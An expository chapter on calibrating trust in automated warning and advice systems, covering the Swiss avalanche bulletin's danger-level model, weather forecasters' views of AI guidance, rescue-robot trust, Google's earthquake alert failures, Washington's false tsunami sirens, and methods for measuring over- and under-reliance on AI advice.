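Nine forecasters take turns writing the Swiss avalanche bulletin, with three on duty at a time. SLF's *How is the avalanche bulletin produced?* explains that each joins the trio as a newcomer, becomes the principal at the next roster change, and then stays on as a substitute, so knowledge of the snowpack passes from group to group. They start work on the next day's forecast before midday, using data from about 180 automatic stations, reports from more than 200 observers, and several models. At 3 pm the principal presents an analysis and the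 group compares assessments. The bulletin comes out at 5 pm. The forecasters meet again at 7 am to check for overnight surprises and can publish changes at 8 am.

In the winter of 2021–22, the forecasters began using the danger-level model from the live test described earlier. According to Ottmer's *Artificial intelligence and avalanche warning*, each forecaster first judged the danger alone, and the three then agreed on a forecast at the briefing. They looked at the model's output only after that. If it differed from their forecast, they reviewed their forecast and sometimes changed it. Frank Techel, one of the forecasters, found the model especially useful for drawing the boundaries between regions with different danger levels.

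The model is now used earlier in the process, when forecasters draft the bulletin. Winkler, Trachsel and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE*, describe the drafting software. Each forecaster drafts a forecast for the whole country, and the model adds its own draft as a "virtual forecaster". To make the drafts comparable, the software interpolates the model's results between weather stations and reduces them to what a person would write for each of 149 small regions: a danger level, an elevation and the most dangerous slope directions. In a trial in winter 2023–24, the model's level was within one sub-level (a third of a level) of the published one in 88% of cases. Two human forecasters are that close to each other in 95% of cases.

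### When the model and the forecasters disagree

The software combines the drafts into a starting point for discussion. Winkler and colleagues describe taking the mean, whereas Techel told Hartl (2025), in *World of Science*, that the team takes the median, the middle value. The choice affects how much influence the model has. In these examples, 3+ and 3− are the upper and lower parts of level 3, which the software counts as 3.33 and 2.67:

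| Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Model | Median | Mean, to the nearest sub-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2+ |
| 3+ | 4− | 3+ | 3+ | 3+ |
| 2 | 2+ | 3+ | 2+ | 3− |

If the starting point is the median of the two forecasters' values and the model's, the model can't change it when the forecasters agree but can determine it when they disagree. With the mean, the model always moves the starting point a third of the way from the forecasters' average towards its own value. The median therefore limits the harm from a badly wrong model, but also the benefit when the model is right about something both forecasters missed.

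The forecasters can leave the model out if they think it is wrong, for example because rain has fallen as high as the weather stations. They can also depart from the combined result, but Techel says that anyone who disagrees with it has to explain why to the others, using data where possible. This is meant to stop a strong personality from pushing a forecast through.

If large avalanches have already come down, Techel would trust the forecasters over the model, because they have information about those avalanches that the model lacks. Disagreements are harder to settle when there is a persistent weak layer. As in the live test, the model often lowers the danger level sooner than the forecasters do, and they still don't know which is right. Techel never looks at the instability model's result alone. He also checks whether the layers in the simulated snowpack at several stations are plausible.

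### Drifting towards the model

Combining forecasts reduces error because some of the individual mistakes cancel out, but this works only if people make different mistakes. Suppose three forecasts each have a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between any two of the errors is *r*. The typical error of their average is then

*s* × √((1 + 2*r*) / 3)

If three forecasters each have a typical error of *s* and their errors are unrelated (correlation *r* = 0), averaging their drafts cuts the typical error to 0.58*s*. If each forecaster has shifted towards the model and *r* is 0.8, the error is still 0.93*s*. The three drafts would also agree more often, so the forecasters would feel surer of a result hardly better than one person's.

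Techel told Sciena's *AI* that the models are useful because they make different mistakes from people. That advantage would shrink if forecasters' judgments drifted toward the models' output, and Techel and colleagues think this output has probably influenced the published danger levels already. If SLF retrained the danger-level model on recent bulletins, the model would learn partly from its own earlier output.

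Published danger levels may already influence the observers who report to forecasters. PowderGuide cites Rudi Mair of the Tyrolean avalanche warning service as saying that observers often lower their own danger rating only after the published level has dropped. The forecasters then receive ratings that seem to confirm their forecast but partly repeat it.

Writing down a judgement before looking at the model keeps that judgement independent of the model, and forecasters did this in the 2021–22 routine. Drafting separately still keeps forecasters independent of one another, but not of the models they consult while drafting.

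Evidence from geopolitical forecasting suggests that seeing a model first can help. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), people who could see a model's forecast before making their own produced combined forecasts with 6% better Brier scores than people without access. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated chance and what happened, counted as 1 or 0.) Because the comparison group never saw the model, the study supports consulting a good model but doesn't show whether people should do so before or after forming their own view. Forecasters who write a draft, look at the model and then revise also get its information, and they leave a record of what they thought without it. A warning service could compare the two orders by hiding the model until the drafts are in on randomly chosen days, then scoring both sets of forecasts against recorded avalanches.

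### What weather forecasters want to know about AI guidance

Before forecasters use a model's output, they have to decide whether it deserves attention. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters from different US National Weather Service offices between October 2021 and May 2022. The forecasters had a median of 16 years' experience at the service. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and introduced one of two prototypes that forecast up to 36 hours ahead. Nine forecasters saw a tool that gave the chance of different types of storm, and seven saw one that gave the chance of large hail.

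The forecasters read a short introduction and rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then opened six electronic notes about it, thinking aloud, and sorted each by whether it raised, lowered or did not affect the tool's trustworthiness. Finally, they rated the tool again.

| What the note described | Raised | No effect | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| How the developers trained it | 11 | 2 | 1 |
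| How well it had performed in tests | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Who developed it | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| An interactive display (storm tool) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The input data (hail tool) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Results when fed by a different weather model (storm tool) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Comparison with the official hail forecast (hail tool) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Forecasters who gave the same answer had different reasons for it. Some liked that people had labelled the storms used to train the tool, while others pointed out that experts often disagree about storm types. Forecasters were most doubtful after reading a note that the developers had trained the storm tool on one weather model and then applied it to another.

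The first ratings ran from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ran from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. One forecaster's rating rose from 2 to 8, but that forecaster still wanted personal experience with the tool before trusting it further. Calling the tool "AI" or just "new guidance" made no meaningful difference to these results.

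The interviews show what forecasters look for, but not whether their trust was calibrated. Almost every note raised trust, including the one about who had made the tool. No group saw a poor tool described equally well, so nobody knows whether the notes would have helped forecasters spot one. No group rated a tool twice without reading the notes, so some of the rise may have come from spending an hour with the tool. Sixteen people are too few to represent the whole service, and Cains and colleagues point out that what forecasters say in an interview may differ from what they do during a storm.

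### Useful guidance that goes unused

New automated guidance deserves caution. In slides for an online meeting in November 2025, Avalanche.report (2025), the warning service for Tyrol and two neighbouring Italian provinces, recommended learning about the new snow models but not fully depending on them for decisions yet. *AICON* describes months of comparison by working forecasters as essential before a weather service puts a new model into full use. Caution becomes under-trust when people still don't rely on a guide whose record justifies relying on it.

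Lack of time is one cause. The American forecasters said they had more tools than they could look at, and under pressure they turned to familiar ones. One said that new products were "where it starts to pile on". Forecasters accepted a new tool more readily when it filled a gap. They welcomed the storm tool at once because storm type is hard to predict, whereas the hail tool resembled a forecast they already had.

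Lack of explanation is another cause of distrust. One forecaster distrusted "black boxes" (systems whose workings users can't see) until after understanding them and seeing them in action. Others didn't need to know how a tool worked if it performed well. In a survey before the interviews, at least half of the 16 participants rated it essential to know when a tool fails, how it performs in tests and how it compares with similar tools. A one-page summary of those facts would probably improve trust calibration more than an explanation of how neural networks work.

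Forecasters may also abandon a tool after one bad day. A tool that is right on 90% of days has about a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten days (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and about an 88% chance in its first twenty. A service that dropped tools at their first mistake would drop most tools this accurate within a month, and the same rule would require it to dismiss its human forecasters.

Personal experience corrects these errors slowly because severe events are rare. Even the twenty years of Swiss data contained so few days at level 4 that the developers had trouble training the model for them, and a forecaster would have to work many winters to see enough of them. Running the tool on past cases is much quicker. Some American forecasters already check after a storm whether a new tool would have helped.

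### Keeping trust good enough for a rescue

Rescue teams that work with robots often have no time for a long trial. After an earthquake, firefighters may have to search a building with machines they have never used. Much research on such teams concerns trust repair, which means regaining trust after a robot makes a mistake, for example with an apology or an explanation. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) reports that studies of these methods have given mixed results. Apologies work better soon after the mistake, explanations work less well when the mistake is serious, and no method has proved best.

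Webb and Hunt propose keeping trust "good enough" throughout a mission, which they call satisficing. How much trust is enough depends on the task. People need to trust a rover more when it works beside a casualty than when it maps an empty building. Trust can therefore become insufficient when the task changes, even if the robot has made no errors.

Before a mission, the team learns what the robots can do and where they are likely to fail, and agrees on when each should work alone, under supervision or by remote control. During the mission, software estimates trust from signs such as how often people override a robot. If trust falls short of what the task needs, the team can try to raise it, or reduce the trust required by giving a person more control. For example, a person would take over from an unreliable drone flying near civilians, but could leave a slow rover to map an empty building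 alone. If people trust a robot too much, a timely warning about its limits can lower their trust. Afterwards, the team reviews the records to see whether other actions would have worked better.

An experiment by the same group shows why waiting for a breach of trust can be too late. Twenty-two people each searched a room with two robots, and the researchers cut communication for a time. Webb and Hunt quote one participant who said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead," and added that broken trust was gone for good. Changes in trust also correlated with how closely people moved together with the robot they used most, so movement might give an early sign that trust is slipping.

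The framework as a whole is a proposal, and some of its measurements would be hard to make in the mountains. For example, a rescuer's heart rate rises on a steep slope whether or not she trusts the drone. A bigger problem is that a mission may need more trust than the robot's reliability justifies. If a drone has missed two people, raising the team's trust until they use it again would be a mistake. The team should first check whether the robot is reliable enough for the task, and try to raise trust only if it is. If it isn't, giving a person more control keeps the mission going without over-trust.

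### The simulated search for survivors

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated search to help predict how supervisors' trust changes, as described in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*. A ring of robots looked for 30 survivors scattered over a square 50 kilometres wide. Participants could widen the ring to cover ground faster or narrow it to detect people more reliably. They also did subtraction problems to simulate a supervisor's other duties, and reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points.

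The researchers fitted a simple equation for each moment:

*next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G*

Performance was the recent rate of finding survivors compared with the longer-term rate. The constants *A*, *B* and *G* had one set of values for good spells and another for bad ones, so that trust could fall faster than it rose. The researchers fitted the equation to each person's first session and tested it on the second.

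About 59% of participants had fairly balanced responses. Another 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8%, only about four people, lost it slowly and regained it quickly. The largest prediction error was smaller when each group had its own equation than when one equation covered everybody. For the two smaller groups, it was also smaller than when each person had their own equation, apparently because people's responses changed between sessions. So one training exercise may be of little use for predicting how a particular supervisor will react on the next mission.

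In the group that lost trust quickly, the fitted value of *B* was negative, so within a good or a bad spell, predicted trust fell slightly as searching improved. People are unlikely to have reacted this way. The measure more likely missed what they were responding to. Participants also chose the width of the ring, so they could have partly caused a poor spell.

A real search gives even less feedback, because finding nobody may mean that the drone missed the person or that nobody is there. Suppose rescuers think a missing climber is equally likely to be in a north gully or a south gully. A drone photographs the north gully, and software marks 60 patches that might be clothing. Checking each patch for 30 seconds takes a person half an hour, whereas looking at all 2,000 photographs for a minute each would take 33 hours. None of the patches is the climber. If this procedure would find someone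 in the gully 70% of the time, the chance that the climber is there falls from 50% to 23% (0.15 ÷ 0.65).

The team should search the south gully next but keep the north one on its list. Crossing off the north gully would be over-trust, and repeating the whole search on foot before trying the south gully would be under-trust. Checking the marked patches removes false alarms but doesn't show how often the software misses people. To learn that, the team has to look at some unmarked photographs too, or fly over a volunteer lying among the rocks.

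### Working rules for a team

An avalanche service could put its rules for using a model on one page:

Forecasters should write and save their own drafts before opening the model's forecast. Any forecaster may leave the model out, but must record the reason before seeing the combined result. Anyone may use data to argue for a different warning level. If the team can't agree, the principal forecaster decides and notes the objection. The team should save every draft, the model's forecast and version, the published level and the reason for any difference. Once a month, it should review every large disagreement and a few days when everyone agreed. If the model is unavailable, the team should publish on time without it.

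Recording the reason early prevents a forecaster from excluding the model just because the combined result is unwelcome. Saving the drafts lets a service check whether forecasters are drifting towards the model. PowderGuide's *A day in the life of* (2015) describes how Swiss forecasters archived the data behind their decisions so that they could retrace an assessment later. The last rule follows Techel and colleagues, who advise services to plan for data or equipment failures, with human expertise as a safeguard. Forecasters can provide that safeguard only if they keep practising without the model.

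The review should compare each forecast with observed avalanches and field reports, not with the published level. It should also sort the disagreements by reason. Suppose forecasters excluded the model 20 times in a winter, 10 times because of rain and 10 because of an old weak layer. If they were right in 9 of the rain cases but only 4 of the weak-layer cases, they should keep excluding the model for rain and give it more weight when there is an old weak layer. Because there are so few cases, they should check again the next winter.

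Any member of a rescue team should be able to stop a robot or take over its controls at once, but only the mission leader should be able to give it more autonomy. The log should record who took control, when and why, along with the robot's position and what it had detected. If a rescuer stopped a drone that was working properly, the review should treat this as information about training or the display rather than blame the rescuer, because rescuers who expect blame may hesitate to stop a drone that really is heading for someone.

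## Answering for a false alarm or a missed warning

A forecasting team can review most of its errors in private. But when a false alarm reaches a whole coast or a missed warning leaves millions of phones silent, the public also has to decide how far to trust the guide next time. People can decide well only if the operator tells them what went wrong and whether it could happen again. Google's earthquake alerts largely missed the catastrophic earthquakes in Türkiye in 2023, and in November 2026 Washington State sounded its tsunami sirens when no tsunami was coming.

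### The missed warning in Türkiye

Google's earthquake alert system uses Android phones as seismometers. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains that the sensor that rotates a phone's screen can also pick up an earthquake's first, weaker waves. If a phone is lying still when it detects these waves, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server. The server combines signals from many phones, estimates the earthquake's position and magnitude, and alerts the area where it expects shaking. If the estimated magnitude is too low, the alert area is too small.

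Alerts have two levels. "Be Aware", for light shaking, is an ordinary notification that stays silent on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. "Take Action", for stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm whatever the phone's settings.

At 4:17 am on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Türkiye. It and a second large earthquake later that day killed more than 55,000 people. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, Google's alert system estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9, underestimating the energy released by a factor of more than 20,000. About 10 million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received a Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds to find safety, but the system sent 469. Half a million people got a lower-level alert, which was unlikely to wake them.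 The system also underestimated the second earthquake, for which it sent 8,158 Take Action alerts.

Over several months, BBC reporters looked for people in the earthquake zone who had received a Take Action alert before the first shock, and found none. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well". In 2025, Google's researchers described the failure in *Science* and blamed "limitations to the detection algorithms". When they reran the first earthquake with a changed algorithm, the system generated 10 million Take Action alerts.

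The 2025 account gave the public the size of the error, its cause and what had changed. For two years before that, people in nearly 100 countries had only the claim that the system had performed well. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC she was frustrated that it had taken so long. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, raised the possibility that governments would not build their own warning systems because Google already has one. A country that did this would be trusting Google's system too much, and individual residents could do little about it.

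The rerun is weak evidence that the fault is gone, because the engineers already knew the right answer and could adjust the algorithm to fit it. Stogaitis gives broader evidence, reporting that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 in three years. But typical earthquakes are far smaller than magnitude 7.8, so the median error could halve without any improvement for the largest. The Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, at magnitude 7.7, would be a better test. The BBC asked Google how the system had performed there but had received no answer by publication.

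### What the Marmara earthquake tested

On 23 April 2025 a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, west of Istanbul. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system alerted more than 16 million Android users, with a median warning of 56 seconds. It also reports that 90% of the people counted were in places that shook and had an alert in time (true positives), while about 1% were in places that got an alert without the shaking, giving a precision of 99%. All 13 authors list Google as an employer, so this is the operator's assessment of its own product.

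Those figures cover only the Be Aware alerts. About 8 million people felt moderate or stronger shaking and should have received Take Action. Only 117,000 of them, about 1%, were in places that got it, and it came 7 to 18 seconds after that level of shaking. The Take Action area was too small because the system's estimate had stopped rising at 6.04. Underestimation had again caused a failure at the top alert level, although the estimate was off by 0.16 this time instead of about 3.

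Most of those 8 million had already received a Be Aware alert, and at 12:49 pm many were awake to see it. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that the same alerts would not have woken most people at night, and that judging the system by its Be Aware alerts hides this weakness. They also call a magnitude of 6.2 a "sweet spot", large enough to trigger widespread alerts but below the range where estimates are hardest.

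Their method may also make the result look better than it is. The percentages count everyone living in an alerted area, including people without an Android phone. To map where people felt weak shaking, the researchers partly used a question that Google asked people searching for news of the earthquake, and 97% of the 239,779 who answered had felt it. People who feel nothing seldom search, so the answers could make the shaken area look larger and cause some false alarms to be counted as correct alerts. An outside evaluator could redraw the map without the search data and see how much the 99% changes.

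The alert carried a short survey, which 67,056 people answered. About half said the alert came before the shaking, 27% during it and 23% after. 92% found it useful. Those who said they would trust the alerts less were heavily concentrated among people who got theirs after the shaking. People who felt no shaking were also more likely than average to lose trust, though they were no more likely to call the alert unhelpful.

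It makes sense to lose trust in an alert that comes too late, but the timing depended mostly on distance from the epicentre. Within 50 kilometres, most respondents got the alert during or after the shaking, while most of those 80 to 320 kilometres away got it before. Someone in Izmir who had more than a minute's warning may expect the same next time, even though an earthquake under Izmir could give much less. The survey came with the alert, so people the system failed to alert could not answer it. After a miss like the one in 2023, such a survey would reach hardly any of the people with the best reason to distrust the system.

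### The sirens on the Washington coast

The Washington false alarm was a human error. No model misjudged the danger and no program decided to sound the sirens. Staff at the state's Emergency Management Division received a tsunami warning for Alaska and activated the sirens in Washington. Spokesperson Karina Shagren told reporters, as OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) relates, that they did so "before fully understanding the warning". The most detailed timeline comes from a resident's newsletter, The Seagull Sentinel's *The Night the Sirens Sent Us Up the Hill*:

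| 29 November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:07 pm | A magnitude 7.4 earthquake strikes in the western Aleutian Islands. Parts of Alaska come under a tsunami warning, but Washington never does |
| About 7:25 pm | Sirens start along the Washington coast |
| About 7:50 pm | The sirens stop |
| 8:03 pm | The state posts that there is no tsunami threat |
| 9:18 pm | Pacific County, in the state's south-west corner, posts an explanation |

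People evacuated when the sirens sounded. In Ocean Shores, a town of about 8,000, traffic came to a standstill, and KIRO 7's *False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities* (2026) quotes a resident who had heard of drivers going the wrong way and fighting over road space. The newsletter's author, further south, saw a fast but orderly line of cars. Some people could not make out the words the sirens broadcast. Focal News' *Washington Emergency Management Apologizes for False Tsunami Sirens* (2026) reports that calls flooded the 911 centres and that emergency managers in Grays Harbor County learned of the alarm when the public did.

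That night the state said on social media that it had acted before it "understood the complete picture". On Monday it apologised for the "unnecessary concern, disruption, and panic" and promised a review. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA reviews tsunami siren procedures after false alarm from Alaska earthquake* reports that some residents also complained that no alert had followed the sirens to explain the situation or tell them when it was safe. Pacific County replied that there had never been a threat, "so there was no information to gather". But people parked on a hill in the rain wanted to be told that there was no threat. The state posted this 38 minutes after the first siren, and the county took nearly two hours to explain.

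The case is relevant to automated guides because people who hear a siren can't tell whether a person or a program set it off, and they need the same things from the operator either way. Software could also have prevented the mistake. Weather Service warnings specify the zones they cover, so a program could compare those zones with the sirens an operator has selected and ask for confirmation if none match.

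There was time for such a check. State modelling suggests that waves from a huge earthquake off Kodiak, which is closer to Washington than the western Aleutians are, would take more than three hours to arrive. A two-minute confirmation would use about 1% of that time. After an earthquake on the fault just offshore, residents may have only ten minutes to reach high ground, and the same check would use 20% of it. A sensible rule would require a second person to confirm warnings only for distant tsunamis. For near ones, people can treat the strong shaking as their signal to leave.

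The state had already fixed a different fault in the system. In 2018, a county official trying to test his own sirens set off others instead. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the vendor then worked on restrictions to stop counties from activating one another's sirens. The restrictions did not stop the state from activating all of them. In January 2018, many people in Pacific County never received word of a tsunami watch. *Tsunami Watch Leads To 'Serious Breach Of Public Trust'* (Banse, 2018) reported later that month that managers said they had fixed the glitch. But the county also lacked a good way to send an all-clear, as its emergency director acknowledged that year, and residents were still asking for one in 2026.

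The Washington Emergency Management Division's *United States Tsunami Alerting Assessment 2026 Executive Summary* (2026), which predates the false alarm, gives high priority to clarifying or dropping the phrase "danger still being evaluated" in tsunami messages. On 29 November, the warning centre was still evaluating the danger to the rest of the West Coast when the sirens sounded. The state has not said whether that wording confused its staff, and its review should address that question.

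### Telling people that it is over

Residents' complaints about silence fit the experimental evidence. Walpole, Sutton and Olson (2025), in *Are we safe yet?*, showed 815 residents of Portland, Oregon, an emergency alert about an earthquake, a bomb threat or a wildfire. Some then saw a follow-up about the alert's status, such as that it had expired or that officials had cancelled it. Others saw a follow-up saying that the danger was over and what they could now do, and a control group saw none.

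People who got a follow-up found the messages easier to understand and act on. They also felt less fear and anger, and thought the organisation more credible and open. On many of these measures, the message about the danger did clearly better than the one about the alert. After reading "There is no tsunami. You can go home", a driver on the hill doesn't have to work out whether the road home is safe, as they would after reading "The tsunami warning has been cancelled".

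The participants read about an imagined emergency, and the study measured their opinions, not their behaviour. It also tested how to close an alert, not how to admit that one was a mistake. A correction might lower an organisation's credibility at first, because it reveals an error some people had not noticed. It would still help people calibrate their trust and get them off the road.

### Mistakes by machines and by people

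People may forgive a person's mistake more readily than a program's. In July 2025, communication researchers described an experiment that would test this with 420 people in a disaster-prone community. Participants would see a hurricane alert in a simulated social media feed, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. Half the alerts would give a shelter address and route that local people could easily recognise as wrong. Participants would then rate the alert's credibility and say how likely they were to follow it. The researchers expect an AI's mistake to reduce trust more, because earlier studies found that people often judge AI failures more harshly when the stakes are high. They have not yet presented results.

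Even if the prediction is right, the harsher reaction may be reasonable, because an error matters more if it is likely to happen again. A faulty program will repeat its error on every phone whenever the same conditions occur, until someone fixes it. A tired duty officer may never make the same mistake again, although the next officer might. Once the program is fixed, it may then be less likely than the rescue staff to repeat the error, because the fix lasts unless someone undoes it, while training fades and staff leave.

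Shagren said that the staff had "the absolute best intentions". That is a reason not to blame them, but it doesn't help residents judge whether the next siren is more likely to be real.

### After an error

An operator's first job is to limit the harm, and its second is to help people decide how much to trust the guide from then on. The steps are similar for both kinds of error:

| Step | After a false alarm | After a missed warning |
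|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Cancel the alert on every channel that carried it | Tell people not to count on the guide until engineers understand the fault |
| Say what happened | "We sounded the sirens by mistake" | "We sent 469 top-level alerts when 10 million people needed one" |
| Say what to do now | Go home, and follow the next warning | Expect aftershocks, and follow the official warnings |
| Publish the cause | What staff or software misread, and why no check caught it | Which estimate was wrong, and by how much |
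| Show what changed | Drills that include warnings for other places | Results from new events as well as a replay of the old one |

The first three steps should take minutes. After the first earthquake in Türkiye, the system's estimate was about three magnitudes below what the seismic agencies measured, and a program that compared the two could have raised an alarm at Google long before the second earthquake that day. In Washington, the state could have sent this to phones by the time the sirens stopped:

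> Washington Emergency Management, 7:50 pm. There is no tsunami threat to Washington. We sounded the sirens by mistake. You can go home now. Roads are crowded, so drive slowly. If you ever feel strong shaking at the coast, go to high ground at once, even if no siren sounds.

The last sentence gives people a reason to leave that doesn't depend on the sirens. This matters because a false alarm can lead to the cry-wolf effect, which Matt Lessnau, a city councillor in Ilwaco, fears.

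Finding the cause takes longer, but an operator can publish what it knows and say when it will publish the rest. If it waits until the investigation is complete, people have to decide how much to trust the system without the facts, as they did for two years after the earthquake in Türkiye. Someone other than the operator should check the repair, or at least have the data to do so.

### Apologies without repairs

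Some experiments with robots have found that apologies can restore trust, but they don't make a guide more reliable. Suppose an earthquake system gives timely warning of half of all severe earthquakes, but a family believes it catches nine in ten. After a miss, they correctly lower their estimate to five in ten and decide to fix the heavy wardrobe to the bedroom wall instead of counting on the phone to wake them. Then the company apologises so well that they return to nine in ten, over-trust the system again and leave the wardrobe loose.

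If engineers had improved the system until it was right eight times in ten, the family should have raised their trust in it from five in ten to eight, and an announcement with the evidence would have helped them do so.

The Aleutian earthquake that set off the error in Washington also produced an automated false alarm. Phones in Unalaska, Alaska, received alerts to move to high ground although the town was outside the warning area. KUCB's *Why Unalaska phones got a tsunami alert* (2026) explains that the Weather Service warns small zones, while the phone alert system divides the Aleutians into two large areas and alerts every phone in an area if any part of it is under a warning. Federal agencies tried to fix the mismatch in 2019, but the change was reversed, apparently for fear that it would overload their systems.

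Dave Snider of the National Tsunami Warning Center apologised to the town's emergency planning committee, called the mismatch "a known issue" and said he could not promise when the agencies would fix it. An apology without a repair would normally risk over-trust, but Snider also told residents what the fault was and that it remained. They can now lower their trust in one specific respect, treating a phone alert in Unalaska as good evidence that a tsunami warning covers some part of the western Aleutians but weak evidence that it covers the town.

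The city manager said people should treat a phone alert as a reason to act, and also check the radio, the city's own channels and its text message service, which correctly reported that evening that Unalaska was outside the warning. The silence of the town's sirens was weaker evidence of this, because a windstorm was shaking the houses and sirens also stay silent when they lose power.

Washington's residents know less about their sirens than Unalaska's residents know about their phones, because the state has not yet explained why a warning for Alaska could set off every siren on the coast. Until it does, they have reason to trust the sirens less. They should still drive uphill when one sounds, because losing an evening to another false alarm is much better than being caught in a tsunami.

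## Testing whether users trust the guide to the right degree

After an error, an operator can explain what went wrong, but only a test of the users can show whether their trust now matches the guide's reliability. This test requires the guide's forecasts and a record of what happened, as a test of the guide does, but also a record of what users did with each piece of advice and some idea of what they would have done without it.

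### Asking people how much they trust it

Questionnaires are the quickest test. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use generative AI, describes a 12-question and a 3-question version of the Trust in Automation Scale. Scores on both changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But according to the review, a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgement.

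Subtracting the guide's reliability from the user's score doesn't solve this, because the two numbers are on different scales. A hiker who rates her trust at 70 out of 100 isn't necessarily predicting that the app will be right 70% of the time. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried a version of the subtraction in a chatbot. During each conversation, software estimated the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness. In all 15 test sessions, the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark, not from evidence about the task, so the initial gap between the two estimates revealed little about that task. Ding and colleagues conclude that a calibration test should use the evidence itself, not the difference between two scores.

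People also struggle to separate trust from related judgments. In the skin-lesion experiment described earlier, Ventura and colleagues had participants rate how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. The correlations between these ratings were between 0.87 and 0.93. A 30-question survey about the system as a whole was also less sensitive than ratings of single predictions to what participants had learned about the system's limits. If testers do use a questionnaire, they should ask about particular cases.

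People's reports can also differ from their behaviour. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because social barriers kept them from asking the experts. A novice hiker might likewise trust a ranger more than a chatbot but ask the chatbot to avoid looking foolish. Wagner found that the paths people took in simulated evacuations often contradicted their accounts. Some who ended up with the crowd had first set off towards the robot's exit.

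### Counting how often people follow advice

Watching what people do avoids these problems, but the simplest counts have others. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer to match it.

The agreement rate includes cases in which the advice made no difference, such as when an app recommends the left-hand slope to a skier who had already chosen it. The rate also mixes good advice with bad, so it can match the app's accuracy even when a user trusts the app at the wrong times. For example, if an app is right 80% of the time, a user could follow 80% of its advice by taking all 40 wrong recommendations out of 200 and only 120 of the 160 right ones. Counting how often users change their minds leaves out the cases that the advice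 didn't affect, but it still mixes good advice with bad.

To measure reliance on each kind of advice, testers can ask people to choose, show them the advice and let them choose again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four results when either the person or the AI starts out wrong:

| First choice | Advice | Person keeps the first choice | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
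| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

Testers then report two rates: how often people gave up a right choice because of wrong advice, and how often they kept a wrong choice despite right advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports both for teams answering questions with the help of two AI models. The teams were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, and they rejected right advice in 3.9% of the cases where it would have corrected them. When both models gave the same wrong answer, the rate of being misled rose above 10%. Hikers face that situation when a chatbot and a trail app draw on the same outdated description.

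The two-step method makes people commit to an answer before they see any advice, which is known to reduce over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis list this among the few measures that helped, yet 20 of their 22 experiments used it as the test method. On a mountain, many people open the app before they have formed an opinion, so these experiments may understate how much people over-rely. Testers can check by showing the advice straight away to some participants, chosen at random, and comparing them with a group that has no guide. This measures the effect on the group but doesn't identify which individuals changed their minds.

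### Two groups and one app

Suppose an app recommends a route at 200 forks in the trail, and 160 of its recommendations are right. Following a wrong one takes hikers onto dangerous ground. Rejecting a right one sends them on a needless detour, and rejecting a wrong one always leads to the right choice. Group A follows 150 of the right recommendations and 30 of the wrong ones, while group B follows 120 and 10. If a needless detour costs 1 and following wrong advice costs 10, the results are:

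| | Group A | Group B | Follow everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 160) | 150 | 120 | 160 | 0 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 40) | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Overall rate of following | 90% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Right choices | 160 | 150 | 160 | 40 |
| Cost of errors | 310 | 140 | 400 | 160 |

Group A makes more right choices than Group B and follows the app at a rate closer to its 80% reliability, but it does more than twice as much harm. Group B does less harm overall whenever following wrong advice is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a needless detour, so the testers can rank the groups without knowing exactly how harmful each error is.

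Group A would have made just as many right choices by following the app blindly, and group B does only slightly better than people who ignore it. At these costs, a recommendation is worth following only if its chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. The app is right 80% of the time, so someone who can't tell its good advice from its bad would do better to ignore it. The test therefore needs a group without the app. If that group's errors cost 130 over the same forks, even group B would have done better without the app.

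*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides such losses into reliance loss, which comes from following advice too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Group A followed 180 recommendations, so at least 20 had to be wrong, which gives a reliance loss of 200. The other 110 of its total loss of 310 is discrimination loss. Group B followed 130 recommendations, which could all have been right, leaving 30 needless detours. Its reliance loss is therefore 30, and its discrimination loss is 110, the same as group A's.

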